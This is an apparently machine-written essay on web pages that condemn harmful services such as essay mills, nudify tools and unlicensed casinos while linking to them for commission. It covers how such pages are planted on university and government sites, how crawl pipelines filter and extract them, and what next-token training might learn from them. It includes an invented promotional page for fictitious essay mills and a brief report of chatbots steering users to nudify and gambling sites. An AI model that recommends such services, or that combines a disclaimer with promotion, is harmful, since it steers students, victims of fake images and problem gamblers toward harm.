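# What language models learn from web pages that condemn a harm while promoting it

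## What these pages are and how they reach a language model

*Condemn-and-promote pages* are web pages that express disapproval of a harmful service and also direct readers to it. A typical one says that the service is dishonest or harmful, then ranks the companies that sell it and links to each of them. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, learn mostly from text that automated crawlers copy from the web, so these pages can end up in their training data. It is not obvious whether a model would learn the disapproval, the promotion, the habit of combining the two, or only the names of the services.

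People usually write such pages for *affiliate marketing*, promotion that earns a commission on the visitors or customers a page sends to a seller. *An Empirical Study of Affiliate Marketing Disclosures on YouTube and Pinterest* (Mathur, Narayanan and Chetty, 2018) describes how this works. Sellers and publishers sign up with an affiliate network, which gives each publisher web addresses containing that publisher's own code. When a reader buys through one of those addresses, the seller pays the publisher a commission through the network. The publisher therefore needs traffic, and much of it comes from *search engine optimization* (SEO), which means writing and placing pages so that search engines rank them highly. *Is Google Getting Worse?* (Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues, 2024) describes the resulting conflict of interest. Because readers trust the search engine, they also trust whatever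 it ranks first, so a publisher can gain more by working on the ranking than by writing a better review.

### An invented example

The page below and the companies in it are fictitious. The page is about essay-writing services, which sell coursework that students hand in as their own. Universities call this practice contract cheating.

> **Are Essay-Writing Services Cheating? Our Honest Answer**
>
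> Yes. Handing in work that someone else wrote is dishonest, and it is unfair to the classmates who did their own. We do not condone it.
>
> Still, deadlines pile up, and thousands of students turn to these services every term. If you are going to be one of them, at least avoid the scams. We compared the most popular:
>
> 1. Quillmoor, 9.6/10. Fast and discreet. **Try Quillmoor**
> 2. Draftwick, 9.1/10. Best value for long papers. **Try Draftwick**
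> 3. Paperfen, 8.7/10. Friendly support at any hour. **Try Paperfen**
>
> *A word on ethics: please treat any paper you buy as a study aid, and follow your university's rules.*

The *stated norm* of a text is what it says people ought or ought not to do. On this page, it is that students should not hand in bought work. The *revealed incentive* is what the text's structure shows its author wants readers to do, which here is to press a button. The buttons are the clearest sign of this, but it also matters that no company scores badly and that the page never suggests asking a tutor for more time. Even the closing comment on ethics fits the sales pitch. *International Predictors of Contract Cheating in Higher Education* notes that many real companies in the trade promote themselves as merely a study aid.

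The sentence about thousands of students carries a *descriptive norm*, which is what a text implies people commonly do, whether or not it approves. The term comes from social psychology. In *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct* (1990), Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren separated descriptive norms (what most people do) from injunctive norms (what most people approve or disapprove of). They argued that the two are easy to confuse, because people mostly do what others approve of, but that each affects behavior differently. A descriptive norm works as evidence that what everyone does is probably sensible. *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings* (2022) applies the same distinction to machines that learn norms from sentences, where "You should share with others" is injunctive and "People often run in the park" is descriptive.

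On a condemn-and-promote page, the message about what people should do conflicts with the message about what they actually do, and in people the second can have the stronger effect. *Managing social norms for persuasive impact* (Cialdini, Demaine and colleagues, 2006) tested this in an Arizona national park where visitors were taking petrified wood as souvenirs. The researchers placed marked pieces along three paths and varied the sign at the entrance. When the sign read "Please don't remove the petrified wood from the park", visitors took 5 of 300 pieces (1.67%). When it complained that many past visitors had removed wood, they took 19 of 240 (7.92%). When it praised the majority who had left the wood alone, they took 5.00%, which was close enough to the rate for the complaint that the difference could be chance. All four signs carried a message about the wood, so the experiment doesn't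 show how much visitors would take with no sign. Because it tested only people, it also can't show whether a language model might learn from the complaint as well as from the rule, but it makes the question reasonable.

A descriptive norm can also be false. Rundle, Curtis and Clare (2019), in *Why Students Do Not Engage in Contract Cheating*, put the share of students who pay for coursework at about 3%. Estimates vary widely. *International Predictors of Contract Cheating in Higher Education* cites a review of 65 studies with a historical average of 3.52% but 15.7% since 2014, and cautions that definitions differ. On any of these numbers, most students do not pay for coursework, contrary to the impression the invented page leaves.

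### Pages that resemble it

Four other kinds of page share some of these features.

| Page | Disapproves of the trade? | Steers readers to a seller? | Author earns from the visit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condemn-and-promote page | Yes | Yes | Usually |
| News report that names a service | Often, through the people it quotes | No, though it gives the name | No |
| Harm-reduction guide | Sometimes | Rarely | No |
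| Plain advertisement | No | Yes | Yes, or the seller wrote it |
| Sincere critical review with affiliate links | Sometimes; more often of particular sellers | Yes, to those that pass | Yes |

The news report and the advertisement are fairly easy to tell apart from the invented page, since the report lacks the steering and the advertisement lacks the disapproval. The harm-reduction guide is harder to distinguish. It is written to limit the damage to people who will use a service whatever anyone says, so it may well contain the same sentence, "if you are going to do it anyway". But a real guide would follow that sentence with advice such as what to do if a seller threatens to report a customer to the university. That advice is equally useful whichever company is involved, so the guide doesn't need to rank companies.

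A rough test for the critical review is to remove the disapproval and see whether the advice would change. On the invented page it wouldn't, and Quillmoor would still score 9.6. In a sincere review, the criticism lowers the scores and may lead the author to tell readers not to buy from anyone, giving up the commission.

Many cases are unclear, partly because payment is hard to see. The US Federal Trade Commission expects publishers to disclose a connection to a seller when readers would not expect it and it would affect how they judge the recommendation. In data from 2017, Mathur and colleagues found disclosures on only 10.49% of YouTube videos with affiliate links and 7.03% of Pinterest posts with them. Undisclosed payment is no easier to spot in articles. In *GEOHunter*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a Chinese network of paid articles. Many were *listicles*, which rank products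 and so pass off an advertisement as the answer to a shopper's question. The researchers could be certain of payment for only two articles, which they had ordered themselves for a made-up company, and had to infer it for the rest.

Quality is also hard to judge by eye. The two lead researchers on Bevendorff and colleagues' team independently sorted review sites into classes ranging from authentic testers to outright spam, and they agreed on about three quarters of them. Seven of their disagreements were over whether a site was a magazine or a "review farm" (a producer of low-effort listicles with some editorial content on the side), and five were over whether it was a review farm or spam.

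A reviewer may sincerely think the whole trade is wrong and still link to it for commission. That review is a condemn-and-promote page under the definition above, which depends on what a page does, regardless of what its author feels. This seems the right definition for a study of training, because two pages with the same words give a model the same material to learn from, even if their authors had different motives.

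### From web page to trained model

A language model uses billions of internal numbers to assign a probability to each possible next *token* (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. In *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of training, developers run the model over a vast body of text, and an automatic procedure repeatedly adjusts those numbers to make the token that actually came next more probable. Developers don't label which sentences are sincere and which are there to sell something.

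The text comes largely from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages that anyone can download. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 245 billion raw pages as the starting point for its web data, drawn from Common Crawl and commercial suppliers. That is far too many for people to read, so software has to decide which pages to keep. Most commercial developers publish little about how their software does this, but Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, released the data and code for every stage of an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, which makes it a good example. Its pipeline is probably not unusual, since *FLUX* (2026) describes existing Common Crawl pipelines as largely alike in their core design.

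The first step is *text extraction*, in which a program discards the page's code and keeps what looks like the main text. In *CuraWeb* (2026), another large training dataset, this step removes headers, footers and "advertisement noise". Extraction commonly removes the web addresses behind links too, which affects what a model could learn about promotion. Some text is missing even before extraction, because Common Crawl does not open pages in a browser and so captures little of pages built by scripts (*DeGenTWeb*, 2026). If the invented page loaded its ranked list by script, the archive might contain the condemnation but none of the listed companies.

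Filters for unwanted material come next. A *harm filter* is a classifier or word list that removes or labels harmful documents. A blocklist is a cruder tool that drops pages by their address. *From Data to Device* (2026) describes one with categories such as adult content, advertising, malware, phishing and fake news. The invented page contains no obscenity or malware, so such a list would stop it only if the site were already on it, perhaps under advertising. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) adds a classifier for sensitive content, which examines the page's text. Olmo 3's web pipeline used a blocklist for spam and adult sites, a check for common spam phrases, and rules on length, repetition and language. These steps cut 252.6 billion documents to 38.8 billion.

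Removing duplicates brought that down to 9.7 billion. This step may matter more than it seems for promotional pages, because it merges near-identical copies on different sites. A publisher who posts the same article on fifty domains may get one copy into the training data, but could get all fifty in by rewording it each time.

A *quality classifier*, a small model, then scores the surviving pages by how useful they look for training. Ettinger and colleagues trained theirs to distinguish question-and-answer collections, chatbot conversations and plain-language explanations from a sample of ordinary web text. They divided each topic into twenty bands by score and drew more heavily on the higher ones. In their example, the bottom 40% of a topic is left out and the top 5% appears seven times. How often a page appears in the training data therefore depends on a score that doesn't directly measure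 honesty.

With academic papers, code and other sources added, the result came to about 5.9 trillion tokens. Pretraining on it produces a *base model*, a model that continues text, though Olmo 3's also had two shorter rounds of training on more specialized text after pretraining. Given the first half of the invented page, a base model would write a plausible second half. Whether that half contains a ranked list depends on what usually followed such openings in its training data.

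*Post-training* turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Developers show the model examples of good answers, then pairs of answers in which one is better, and then often reward it for answers that pass a check. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which reused the Olmo 3 recipe without the final step, reports 2.1 million examples and 150,000 pairs. This is a small amount of data compared with the pretraining text, but it shapes how the model answers users, and developers can use it to teach the model to decline some requests. What an assistant says about essay-writing services therefore reflects both pretraining and post-training, and it can be hard to tell which is responsible.

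### What "a model's norms" can mean

Researchers have to infer a model's norms from its behavior, because it contains no written code of conduct that they could look up. Three things are worth measuring. The first is the *verdicts* it gives, such as whether it says that buying an essay is cheating. The second is the *requests it declines*, such as a request to write an essay for a student to hand in, or to recommend someone who will. Safety researchers often report the reverse, an *attack success rate*, which is the share of harmful requests with which a model complies. The third is the *services it names*. Tang and colleagues use a "naming rate", the share of answers that mention a given company, and found that eight assistants named the network's clients in 52% of answers, against 68% for leading brands in the same categories. They call this an association, not the effect of any article.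 Those assistants were also searching the web as they answered, so a page could affect the answer without having been in the training data.

Keeping the measures separate helps because training can change one without changing the others. Suppose a model was trained on many pages like the invented one. If it learned only the disapproval, it would call contract cheating wrong but be no more likely than before to recommend a seller. If it learned the promotion, it would name sellers more freely and perhaps refuse less often. If it learned to combine the two, it would condemn the practice and then list three companies, yet still get full marks on a test that scored only verdicts. If it learned only names, it could state what Quillmoor sells, but its verdicts and refusals would not change.

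A direct test would train two otherwise identical models, one on pages like this and one on the same pages with the promotion cut out, and compare their statements, their refusals and whom they name. No published experiment appears to have done this. The available evidence is indirect and comes from experiments on other kinds of text, tests of the filters, and the answers of finished assistants whose training data is mostly secret. The relevance of each source depends on how closely the text involved resembles condemn-and-promote pages and on which of the three measures the researchers used.

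## Reports on how the pages are made and where they are placed

Pages like the invented one seem to exist, although investigators have rarely looked for them specifically. The best evidence concerns *nudify services*, websites that use AI to turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake sexual image, usually of a woman and without her consent. Many people disapprove of the trade, and in the UK the Crime and Policing Act 2026 made supplying the tools a crime. Anyone who wants an article about nudify services to look respectable therefore has a reason to include some criticism.

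Patane's *(Don't) Look at This Photograph* describes how nudify services looked for customers between August 2025 and March 2026. The report comes from Graphika, a company that investigates networks of online accounts. Its researchers used targeted searches, website source code, and tools that show which advertisements are running on social media, but they did not try any of the services. They classed a site as a nudify service only if it openly advertised that it could make sexual images of real people without consent, or if they were highly confident that it could.

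### Articles that a chatbot wrote to order

In February and March 2026, the Graphika researchers found 54 public conversations on Blackbox.ai, an AI platform that lets users share their chats. Timestamps in the pages' code showed that users had created the conversations between October 23, 2025 and March 18, 2026, several on the same day and some within about ten minutes of each other. In similar or nearly identical prompts, users asked for articles that were "SEO friendly" and "ready to rank on Google", with buttons leading to the promoted sites. In several prompts, they also asked for a mention of discount codes.

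Twenty-two of the chats promoted one prominent nudify service. Some of their prompts asked for articles on "teen safety" or on whether the service was legal, and the articles linked directly to it, so a parent looking for a warning could have found an advertisement. These articles come close to condemn-and-promote pages, but Patane does not count them or classify them by how critical they were, and an article on legality could just as easily reassure readers.

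The other chats promoted adult sites or AI companions, chatbots that play a romantic partner. Graphika treats these as a different trade from nudify services, because they don't necessarily use pictures of real people, but the same marketers probably work in both. Of the 54 chats, 44 linked to a single profile page that promoted four companion or adult sites, so at least 12 of the 22 chats for the nudify service must have linked there too. Patane takes the shared profile as a sign that the same person or group made many of the chats, but could not tell whether they meant to publish them. In 2025, search engines indexed conversations that people shared from ChatGPT and Grok, and something similar may have happened here.

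Unlike an ordinary web page, a shared chat displays the prompt above the article, which could matter for training. If a model is trained on the whole chat, its training text includes a request for something that ranks on Google, followed by the article about teen safety. On an ordinary page, the reader has to work out the motive from the buttons and the layout. If the marketer copied the article to another site, it would appear without the prompt and look like any other article.

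### Who pays, and where the visitors come from

Patane judges that the people behind the chats were likely affiliate marketers. Nudify services recruit affiliates openly, on pages that offer partners a share of the revenue. One prominent service claims that its program has generated $2.6 million in profits for affiliates, a figure Patane could not verify. *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026), from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank, also describes a service that claims to have paid out over $2.6 million. That service offered commissions of up to 40%, paid weekly in a cryptocurrency pegged to the dollar. Both reports may well be repeating a claim from the same recruitment page, so they don't independently confirm the figure.

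Formal affiliate programs are fairly common among nudify sites. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue identified 181 websites with nudify tools in March 2026, and at least 12 listed a dedicated affiliate or referral page in their sitemaps. Several more mentioned a program in a footer or policy page. Smaller rewards are more widespread. Bernard (2025), in *New Study Examines Features and Policies for 29 AI ‘Undressing’ Apps*, summarizes research by Kaylee Williams, who found that about two thirds of the apps gave discounts or credits to users who recruited others. These rewards give users a reason to post links, but probably not to write a whole article.

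To find out where customers come from, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue took estimates for the ten most visited sites from SimilarWeb, a company that measures web traffic. These sites received 161 million visits from December 2025 to February 2026:

| Source of the visit | Visits | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, with no link from another site | 84.5 million | 52.5% |
| Unpaid search results | 40.3 million | 25.0% |
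| Links on other websites | 26.0 million | 16.1% |
| Social media | 5.8 million | 3.6% |
| Display advertisements | 4.4 million | 2.7% |

Visits from promotional articles would mostly appear in the third row. If someone searches, opens a list of the "best" apps and clicks on one, the visit is counted as coming from the article rather than from search. The third row also includes visits from directories and any other site with a link, so 16.1% is a rough upper limit for clicks from articles. Even a modest part of 26 million visits would make the articles worth writing.

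When the think tank's researchers searched for common terms on Google, Bing and Yahoo, articles promoting particular apps or bots were among the top results on all three. Some were in niche outlets covering technology or pornography, and others were on unrelated websites, including one about crochet. Publishers who listed nudify bots on the messaging app Telegram often updated their lists as Telegram removed the bots.

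Researchers have also used such lists. For *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem*, Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues (2024) gathered names of nudify sites from campaigning organizations and then from "Top [X]" articles on Google. They stopped finding new names after three articles and had a total of 24 sites. This suggests that articles at the time named many of the same sites, and this repetition could help a model learn the names even if it learned nothing else.

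### Spam on university and government sites

A new website has no reputation, so search engines are unlikely to rank it highly. Advertisers can get around this by putting their advertisements on a site that already has a good reputation. Between August and October 2025, Patane saw Google return PDFs promoting nudify services and AI companions from dozens of university and government websites. The hosts included the University of Wollongong in Australia, Harvard's business school, and agencies of at least four US states, among them New York and California. The PDFs followed a nearly identical format, repeating the trade's key terms around buttons that led to the services. Patane thinks the marketers very likely chose these hosts because search engines treat .edu and .gov addresses as trustworthy.

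Freelance journalist Brian Penny was the first to report the files, according to The Lawrence Times' *Kansas attorney general site hosts illicit content in apparent national scam campaign* (2025). In Kansas, the files appeared under the attorney general's web address, with titles such as "Get Free Cash App Money in 2025" and the name of a nudify tool. The links had stopped working by the next day but were still visible on Google.

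Getting a file onto such a site may not require breaking in. Many agencies let the public attach documents to an online form, and the website may then give each document a public address that search engines can index. In a statement carried by SC Media, Granicus, a software company that supplies thousands of government sites, confirmed that the files had arrived through public forms and said it had blocked public access to uploaded documents. This can't explain every case, since some of the affected sites don't use Granicus. Gizmodo's *U.S. Government Websites Are Hosting PDFs Promoting Porn and Scams* reports that officials in Washington State suspected tools that accept uploads, such as a group calendar at the veterans' department, while Indiana blamed a surge of bots on three of its health department's applications.

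*From Attachments to SEO* (Stivala, Graziano and colleagues, 2023) analyzed 176,208 *clickbait PDFs*, which contain no malware but tempt the reader to click through to a harmful page. Two security companies had collected the files between December 2020 and June 2021. The researchers took a picture of each file's first page, used a neural network to group the ones that looked alike, and checked the groups by hand. Three of the 80 groups held 89% of the files. Two of these used the online game Roblox as bait, and the third imitated the box that asks visitors to prove they are human.

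Files in these three groups shared a structure that makes sense only as an attempt to influence search engines. The first page usually held the bait and its link. Later pages listed links to other PDFs in the same group, because search engines count links when ranking results. The text was full of likely search terms, and the files sat on innocent websites, which search engines tend to rank sooner than newly registered ones.

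To see whether this worked, Stivala and colleagues collected the titles of newly uploaded PDFs in December 2021 and January 2022 and searched for them, running 47,795 queries on each of Google and Bing. They counted any file with the same link structure that appeared in the top ten results, and found 6,022 on Bing and 925 on Google. Searching for an exact title makes a file easier to find, so ordinary users would come across these files less often. The 89% figure covers only files that security companies had flagged as suspicious, so it doesn't apply to PDFs in general. Most of these files led to scams rather than to a service anyone was looking for, but their method closely resembles the one behind the 2025 files.

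A newer technique doesn't require uploading anything. Many websites repeat a visitor's search words on the results page and include them in that page's address. A marketer can therefore write an advertisement into such an address and post the address around the web until a search engine indexes the page with the advertisement on it. *Reflected Search Poisoning for Illicit Promotion* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2024) reports about 11.9 million different advertisements of this kind, for goods and services such as drugs, counterfeits and hacking, on 60,638 innocent websites. Of these websites, 854 belonged to well-known educational institutions and 1,144 to government agencies. The median advertisement was 46 characters long, which is enough for a product and a contact but leaves little room for an ethical comment.

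### Essay mills, casinos and hackers for hire

Companies that write students' coursework were using trusted sites before nudify services were. In August 2021, the UK's quality agency for universities warned that these companies were hacking into university websites to add text with links to their own services, or to redirect links that had led to genuine student support (QAA, 2021). In Times Higher Education's *Essay mills ‘infiltrating university websites’*, the researcher Ridolfo points out that the technique "costs almost nothing", so tricking a few students could be enough to make it pay. One affected page, a student resource at the University of Western Australia, carried an advertisement for an essay contest run by a company that sold essays at A$27.11 per 275 words.

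Essay mills also place articles in local and regional media. Turnitin, which sells plagiarism-detection software and so has an interest in the subject, quotes one such article that congratulates a company for offering examples for students to learn from "without violating any point in the academic integrity code". The writer mentions the rule against cheating only to say that customers won't break it.

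Gambling is the clearest example of how these pages make money. GamStop lets people in the UK bar themselves from licensed gambling sites, and some unlicensed casinos advertise that they are outside it. Their affiliates are in effect looking for people who have tried to stop gambling. A marketer told Press Gazette, a trade publication for journalists, that casinos pay a fixed fee or a share of revenue for each player, or a flat fee for showing a banner. The marketer said a large search-marketing firm can take up to 35% of the money gamblers lose, which gives the firm a reason to find people who will lose a lot.

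The affiliates spend some of this money on websites that already have a good reputation with search engines. SBC News' *Former anti-EU party domain converted to non-GAMSTOP casino platform* (2025) describes how the Brexit Party's old web address came to promote these casinos. Yang (2025), in *The evil duo*, treats the same site as part of a rise in "parasite SEO", the practice of using another site's reputation to rank a page. Ponsford (2026), in *Press Gazette exposé of parasite SEO firm removed from Google results*, reports that the firm Clickout Media bought several news websites to promote online casinos, and that in some cases AI-powered writers replaced the journalists. Google removed some of the sites from its results after the first story appeared.

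The number of casino pages is unclear. Racing Post's *False addresses, fake reviews and media sabotage* found tens of websites promoting casinos as "not on Gamstop", some of them on hijacked addresses. Britain's Gambling Commission sent 260 cease-and-desist notices to advertisers between January 2025 and February 2026, but one advertiser may run many pages, and the Commission will have missed other advertisers.

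Sellers of hacking services have used PDFs too. TechRadar's *Criminals publish ads for hacking services on US government websites* reports that Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found such files on government sites in at least six US states and on the sites of universities including Stanford and Yale. The files offered to break into people's Instagram, Facebook or Snapchat accounts.

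### How much disapproval the pages contain

Most of this material promotes a service without criticizing it. The table records the attitude that each source describes.

| Material | Documented by | Disapproval or disclaimer |
|---|---|---|
| "Best undressing apps" articles | Institute for Strategic Dialogue | Disapproval of use without consent, in some articles |
| Chatbot articles on "teen safety" or legality | Patane | Possible disapproval, not classified |
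| Nudify services' own websites | Gibson and colleagues | Disclaimer on 10 of 20 |
| Nudify PDFs on trusted sites | Patane | None reported |
| Essay-mill article | Turnitin | A claim that the service follows the rules |
| Casino pages outside GamStop | SBC News, Racing Post | None reported; the missing safeguard is the selling point |
| PDFs for hacking services | TechRadar | None reported |

The absence of reported disapproval is only weak evidence that the pages contained none, because these investigators were interested in who was advertising and where, and had little reason to record a sentence of disapproval if they saw one. Still, someone who has filled a PDF with search terms and hidden it on a government server gains little by also sounding responsible.

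The articles in the first row are the closest documented match to the invented page. They begin by recommending tools that can undress women, and only later stress that ethical use requires the reader's own pictures or the explicit permission of the person shown. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue calls these messages "mixed and contradictory", but says only that "some articles" contain them, without giving a number. The articles criticize only using the tools on other people without their permission, while the invented page calls the service itself dishonest. Still, most of the marketing invites that use, with its references to undressing "any woman" or an ex-girlfriend, so the criticism applies to what many customers want.

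On a service's own website, the disclaimer may not be on the same page as the sales pitch. Gibson and colleagues examined 20 nudify sites in July 2024 and found that 10 required the person in the picture to have consented. All 10 stated this in their terms of service, but only seven also showed it to customers during normal use, in an age check or just before generating an image. A crawler would normally save the terms of service and the sales page as separate documents, and might never reach text that appears only after someone uploads a picture. A model could therefore be trained on the sales pitch many times without the disclaimer next to it, whereas an article that contains both would present them together.

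### Whether the pages reach training data

None of these investigators traced a page into a training set. The reports establish that people mass-produce promotional pages for harmful services and that affiliate commissions help to pay for them, but we can't tell from the number of live pages how many ended up in training data. Patane also saw Grok, the chatbot on X, link to nudify services when users asked, but Patane's observation doesn't show where Grok got the names. In Investigate Europe's *AI chatbots lure vulnerable gamblers to unlicensed betting websites*, Paulo Dimas, who heads Portugal's Center for Responsible AI, says that illegal operators publish billions of promotional pages and that models "learn the marketing language of illegal gambling as a primary dialect". Dimas may be right, but offers no measurement of training data.

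A blocklist might not catch these pages, because it is unlikely to include hosts such as Harvard or a state government. Stivala and colleagues checked the PDFs in their three largest groups against Google's list of dangerous addresses and found neither the files nor the sites hosting them on it. Taking a file down may also come too late, since an archive that has already copied it can keep the copy.

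Other features make these pages less likely to enter training data. Removing duplicates should eliminate many pages that follow one template, and rules against repetition should catch text that consists mostly of search terms. A pipeline built only for web pages would miss PDFs, which need different extraction software. Some marketers also hide their sites from crawlers. Patane found Facebook advertisements for nudify services that led to addresses whose code showed signs of *cloaking*, sending crawlers a harmless page and human visitors the real one. An archive that received the harmless page would contain no trace of the service.

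Fluent articles on ordinary websites avoid most of these obstacles. A chatbot can word each one differently, and a simple filter may not flag an article about teen safety as spam. Of the material in these reports, such articles seem the most likely to end up in training data, and they are also the most likely to combine disapproval with promotion.

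## What next-token prediction could learn from them

When an article like this reaches the training data, the model has to predict it one token at a time. The training program scores the predictions with a number known as the *loss*:

> loss = −Σ log p(token | all the tokens before it)

The loss is a sum over every token in the text. The lower the probability the model gave a token, the more that token adds to the loss. Pretraining adjusts the model to reduce the loss.

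On the invented page about essay-writing services, "Handing in work that someone else wrote is dishonest" and "Quillmoor, 9.6/10" both add to the loss, so the model does better if it can predict both the disapproval and the list. The loss doesn't depend on whether a sentence is true or sincere. A model can predict both parts well without holding any view about cheating or favoring the sellers.

A model can't predict well if it ignores the list, though. Suppose 27% of the pages that open by condemning essay mills go on to name a service, and treat this as a single yes-or-no prediction. A model that always gave a probability of 1% would have an average loss of 1.25 (using natural logarithms). Always giving 27% would lower the loss to 0.58, the best any fixed guess can do. Training therefore moves the model's estimate toward the frequency in the data, even if everyone would prefer a lower frequency.

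### Guessing who wrote the page

To improve on a fixed guess, the model needs clues about the author. A newspaper and an affiliate marketer might open with the same sentence about dishonesty, but only the marketer is likely to follow it with a ranked list. The prediction can be written as a mixture over kinds of source:

> p(next | context) = Σ p(next | source, context) × p(source | context)

The context is the text so far, and the sum runs over the kinds of source that could have produced it. Each term is the chance that one kind of source would write these next words, multiplied by the chance that the text came from that kind of source.

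The equation holds for any collection of pages, however they are sorted. It is less certain that language models arrive at their predictions in a similar way. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie and Liang, 2021) argues that they do something like this. A document tends to stay coherent, so a model has to infer a hidden "concept" behind it to continue it. The paper's proof covers artificial text from a mixture of simple statistical processes, and the test used a small artificial dataset. Web pages are much messier, and *A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning* (2024) lists how models acquire such concepts during pretraining as a key challenge for the theory.

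To illustrate the formula, suppose 1,000 pages open by condemning essay mills. Of these, 700 are news or teaching pages that name no service, and 300 are affiliate pages, 90% of which name one. The word "best" appears in the titles of 5% of the news and teaching pages and 80% of the affiliate pages.

| Pages | News or teaching | Affiliate | Chance that a named service follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 700 | 300 | 27% |
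| "Best" in the title | 35 | 240 | 79% |
| No "best" in the title | 665 | 60 | 7% |

In the middle row, 240 of the 275 pages (87%) are affiliate pages. If 90% of affiliate pages name a service regardless of their title, then about 79% of the pages in this row name one. One word nearly triples the chance of a named service, even though the opening condemnation is the same.

A model that used this clue would cut its average loss on the yes-or-no prediction from 0.58 to 0.34. Training therefore favors a model that can tell the two kinds of page apart, even though nobody has labeled them. *The SMeL Test* (2025) points out that pretraining text lacks information about its source, so models have to distinguish sources mainly by superficial features of style. The word "best" is one such feature.

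Filtering may have a limited effect. With the same numbers, suppose a filter removes 200 of the 300 affiliate pages at random. Overall, the chance of a named service falls from 27% to 11%. With "best" in the title, it falls only from 79% to 63%, because most of the remaining pages with that title still come from affiliates. Someone who asks a chatbot which essay service is best gives it the same clue, so a model could rarely mention sellers in general and still be quite likely to name one when asked that question.

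### Four possible lessons

A model could learn from these pages the norm they state, the incentive they reveal, the pattern of disapproving of a harm and then promoting it, or just facts about the services. For each of these, the table shows what a model would predict if it had learned only that.

| What the model learned | "Is it wrong to buy an essay?" | "Which service is best?" |
|---|---|---|
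| Stated norm | Yes | Objects, and is no more likely than before to name one |
| Revealed incentive | Plays the problem down | Names a service and recommends it |
| Joint pattern | Yes | Objects, then names several |
| Bare facts | Same answer as before | No more willing than before, but knows more names if it does answer |

Only "Which is best?" distinguishes learning the stated norm from learning the joint pattern, and it may not distinguish the joint pattern from bare facts. A model that already tended to add a warning and then answer would respond the same way after learning a few more names. Testing for this would require a comparison with a model that learned the same names from neutral text, such as a company register.

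Another useful test would be to ask a question that doesn't mention services, such as "My essay is due tomorrow and I haven't started. What should I do?" A model that had picked up the revealed incentive might suggest a seller unprompted, which would be less likely if it had learned only facts.

A model could learn more than one of these lessons. A base model's predictions depend on the context, so the same model could continue a lecture on academic honesty as a teacher would and "Best essay services" as a marketer would. It might be more useful to ask which contexts bring out which behavior than which lesson the model learned.

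The author's revealed incentive also has an ambiguous effect on a model, which can learn that the author wants clicks without learning to pursue clicks for anyone. Recognizing an affiliate page makes the next line easier to predict, but an assistant could also use that knowledge to warn a student that the "honest answer" they found was probably an advertisement. The training loss is the same however the model later uses the knowledge, so we can't infer that use from the loss.

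### How much of the incentive survives text extraction

The clearest signs that an author earns money from a page are its buttons and the tracking codes in its links. Text extraction may remove both before training.

Developers use different software for this step. *Beyond a Single Extractor* (Li, Gardner and colleagues, 2026) lists the choices made for the largest public datasets. FineWeb and RefinedWeb use a program called Trafilatura, DCLM uses Resiliparse, and Nemotron-CC uses jusText. C4 and Dolma use the plain text that Common Crawl supplies alongside its archive.

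According to Trafilatura's *Python usage*, Trafilatura keeps link addresses only if the developer turns that option on. The sample output in the manual for Resiliparse's *HTML2Text* also leaves out addresses until the developer asks for them, but the function reference lists them as on by default. Whether a dataset built with Resiliparse contains the tracking codes in link addresses may therefore depend on the version and settings.

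Whether a button's words remain depends on how the designer made it. Many buttons are ordinary links with a colored background, so the words "Try Quillmoor" would usually remain. A true button element may disappear along with its words. Trafilatura's *Settings and customization* explains that the program deletes some elements with everything inside them and strips only the tags from others. The page doesn't list them all, but *presets.rs* in html_cleaning, a separate program that imitates a port of Trafilatura, includes buttons, forms and input boxes among the elements to delete. Trafilatura itself may differ in places.

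Text extraction can remove other clues too. Resiliparse reads only the body of a page, so it misses the title shown on the browser tab. In the worked example, that title contained the telling word, although most articles repeat their title as a heading, which Resiliparse would keep. Resiliparse also has a mode that drops menus, sidebars, footers and some advertisements, and Li and colleagues note that DCLM used it. If a site put "we may earn a commission" in its footer, that notice would be missing from the training text.

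Extraction tools sometimes remove the promotion itself. As Li and colleagues describe it, jusText divides a page into blocks and assesses each by its length, its share of links, and how many common words such as "the" it contains. A paragraph about honesty would do well on all three. "Paperfen, 8.7/10. Friendly support at any hour. Try Paperfen" is short, includes a link and has few common words, so jusText might discard it as clutter. The model would then be trained on the condemnation without the list and learn only the stated norm from the page. Trafilatura has an optional setting that discards link-heavy sections, which carries much the same risk.

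Each program handles rankings in tables differently. In the sample that Li and colleagues inspected, jusText generally removed tables, Trafilatura converted them to a simple text format but sometimes lost the contents of cells, and Resiliparse kept them but sometimes ran columns together. The researchers then trained models with 7 billion parameters on data in which one fifth came from pages with tables, changing only the software used to extract those pages. On a test of answering questions about tables, the model scored 11.9% with Resiliparse, 3.7% with Trafilatura and 1.6% with jusText. The choice of extractor can therefore change what a model learns from the same pages, although the test did not involve recommendations.

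The choice of program can even affect whether a page is included in a dataset. Li and colleagues ran the outputs of all three programs through the same filters, and only 39% of the pages that passed did so with more than one program. An affiliate article might therefore appear in one public dataset and not in another for reasons unrelated to its content.

When the list does survive, all its scores are high, every entry ends with "Try", and the article may offer a discount code, as several of the prompts on Blackbox.ai requested. A person who saw only this text would probably guess that it was there to sell something, but would have no proof that anyone had paid. Such proof affects how people judge what they read. *Under the Influence* (2026) cites a finding that people consider scientific research less credible once they learn that it was privately funded. A model that never sees the tracking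 code or the disclosure has to rely on style, which can look much the same when an honest reviewer is enthusiastic.

### The analogy with social norms

Extraction would also keep "Thousands of students turn to these services every term," since it is an ordinary sentence in the main text. In the petrified wood experiment, a similar sentence seemed to weaken the disapproval accompanying it. Cialdini and colleagues argue that complaints about how many people do something wrong also contain the message "Look at all the people who are doing it."

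The experiment covered 2,655 visitors over five weekends. The sign complaining about past thefts led to about twice the theft rate of the other three signs combined, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Wording the rule as "Please leave petrified wood in the park" led to a theft rate of 5.33%, about three times the rate when the sign said "Please don't remove" it. Cialdini and colleagues explain this with their theory that a norm affects behavior only while people are paying attention to it, and that a prohibition holds attention better than a polite request. By that reasoning, a mild "we do not condone it" at the top of an affiliate page might have little effect on someone who has reached the rankings.

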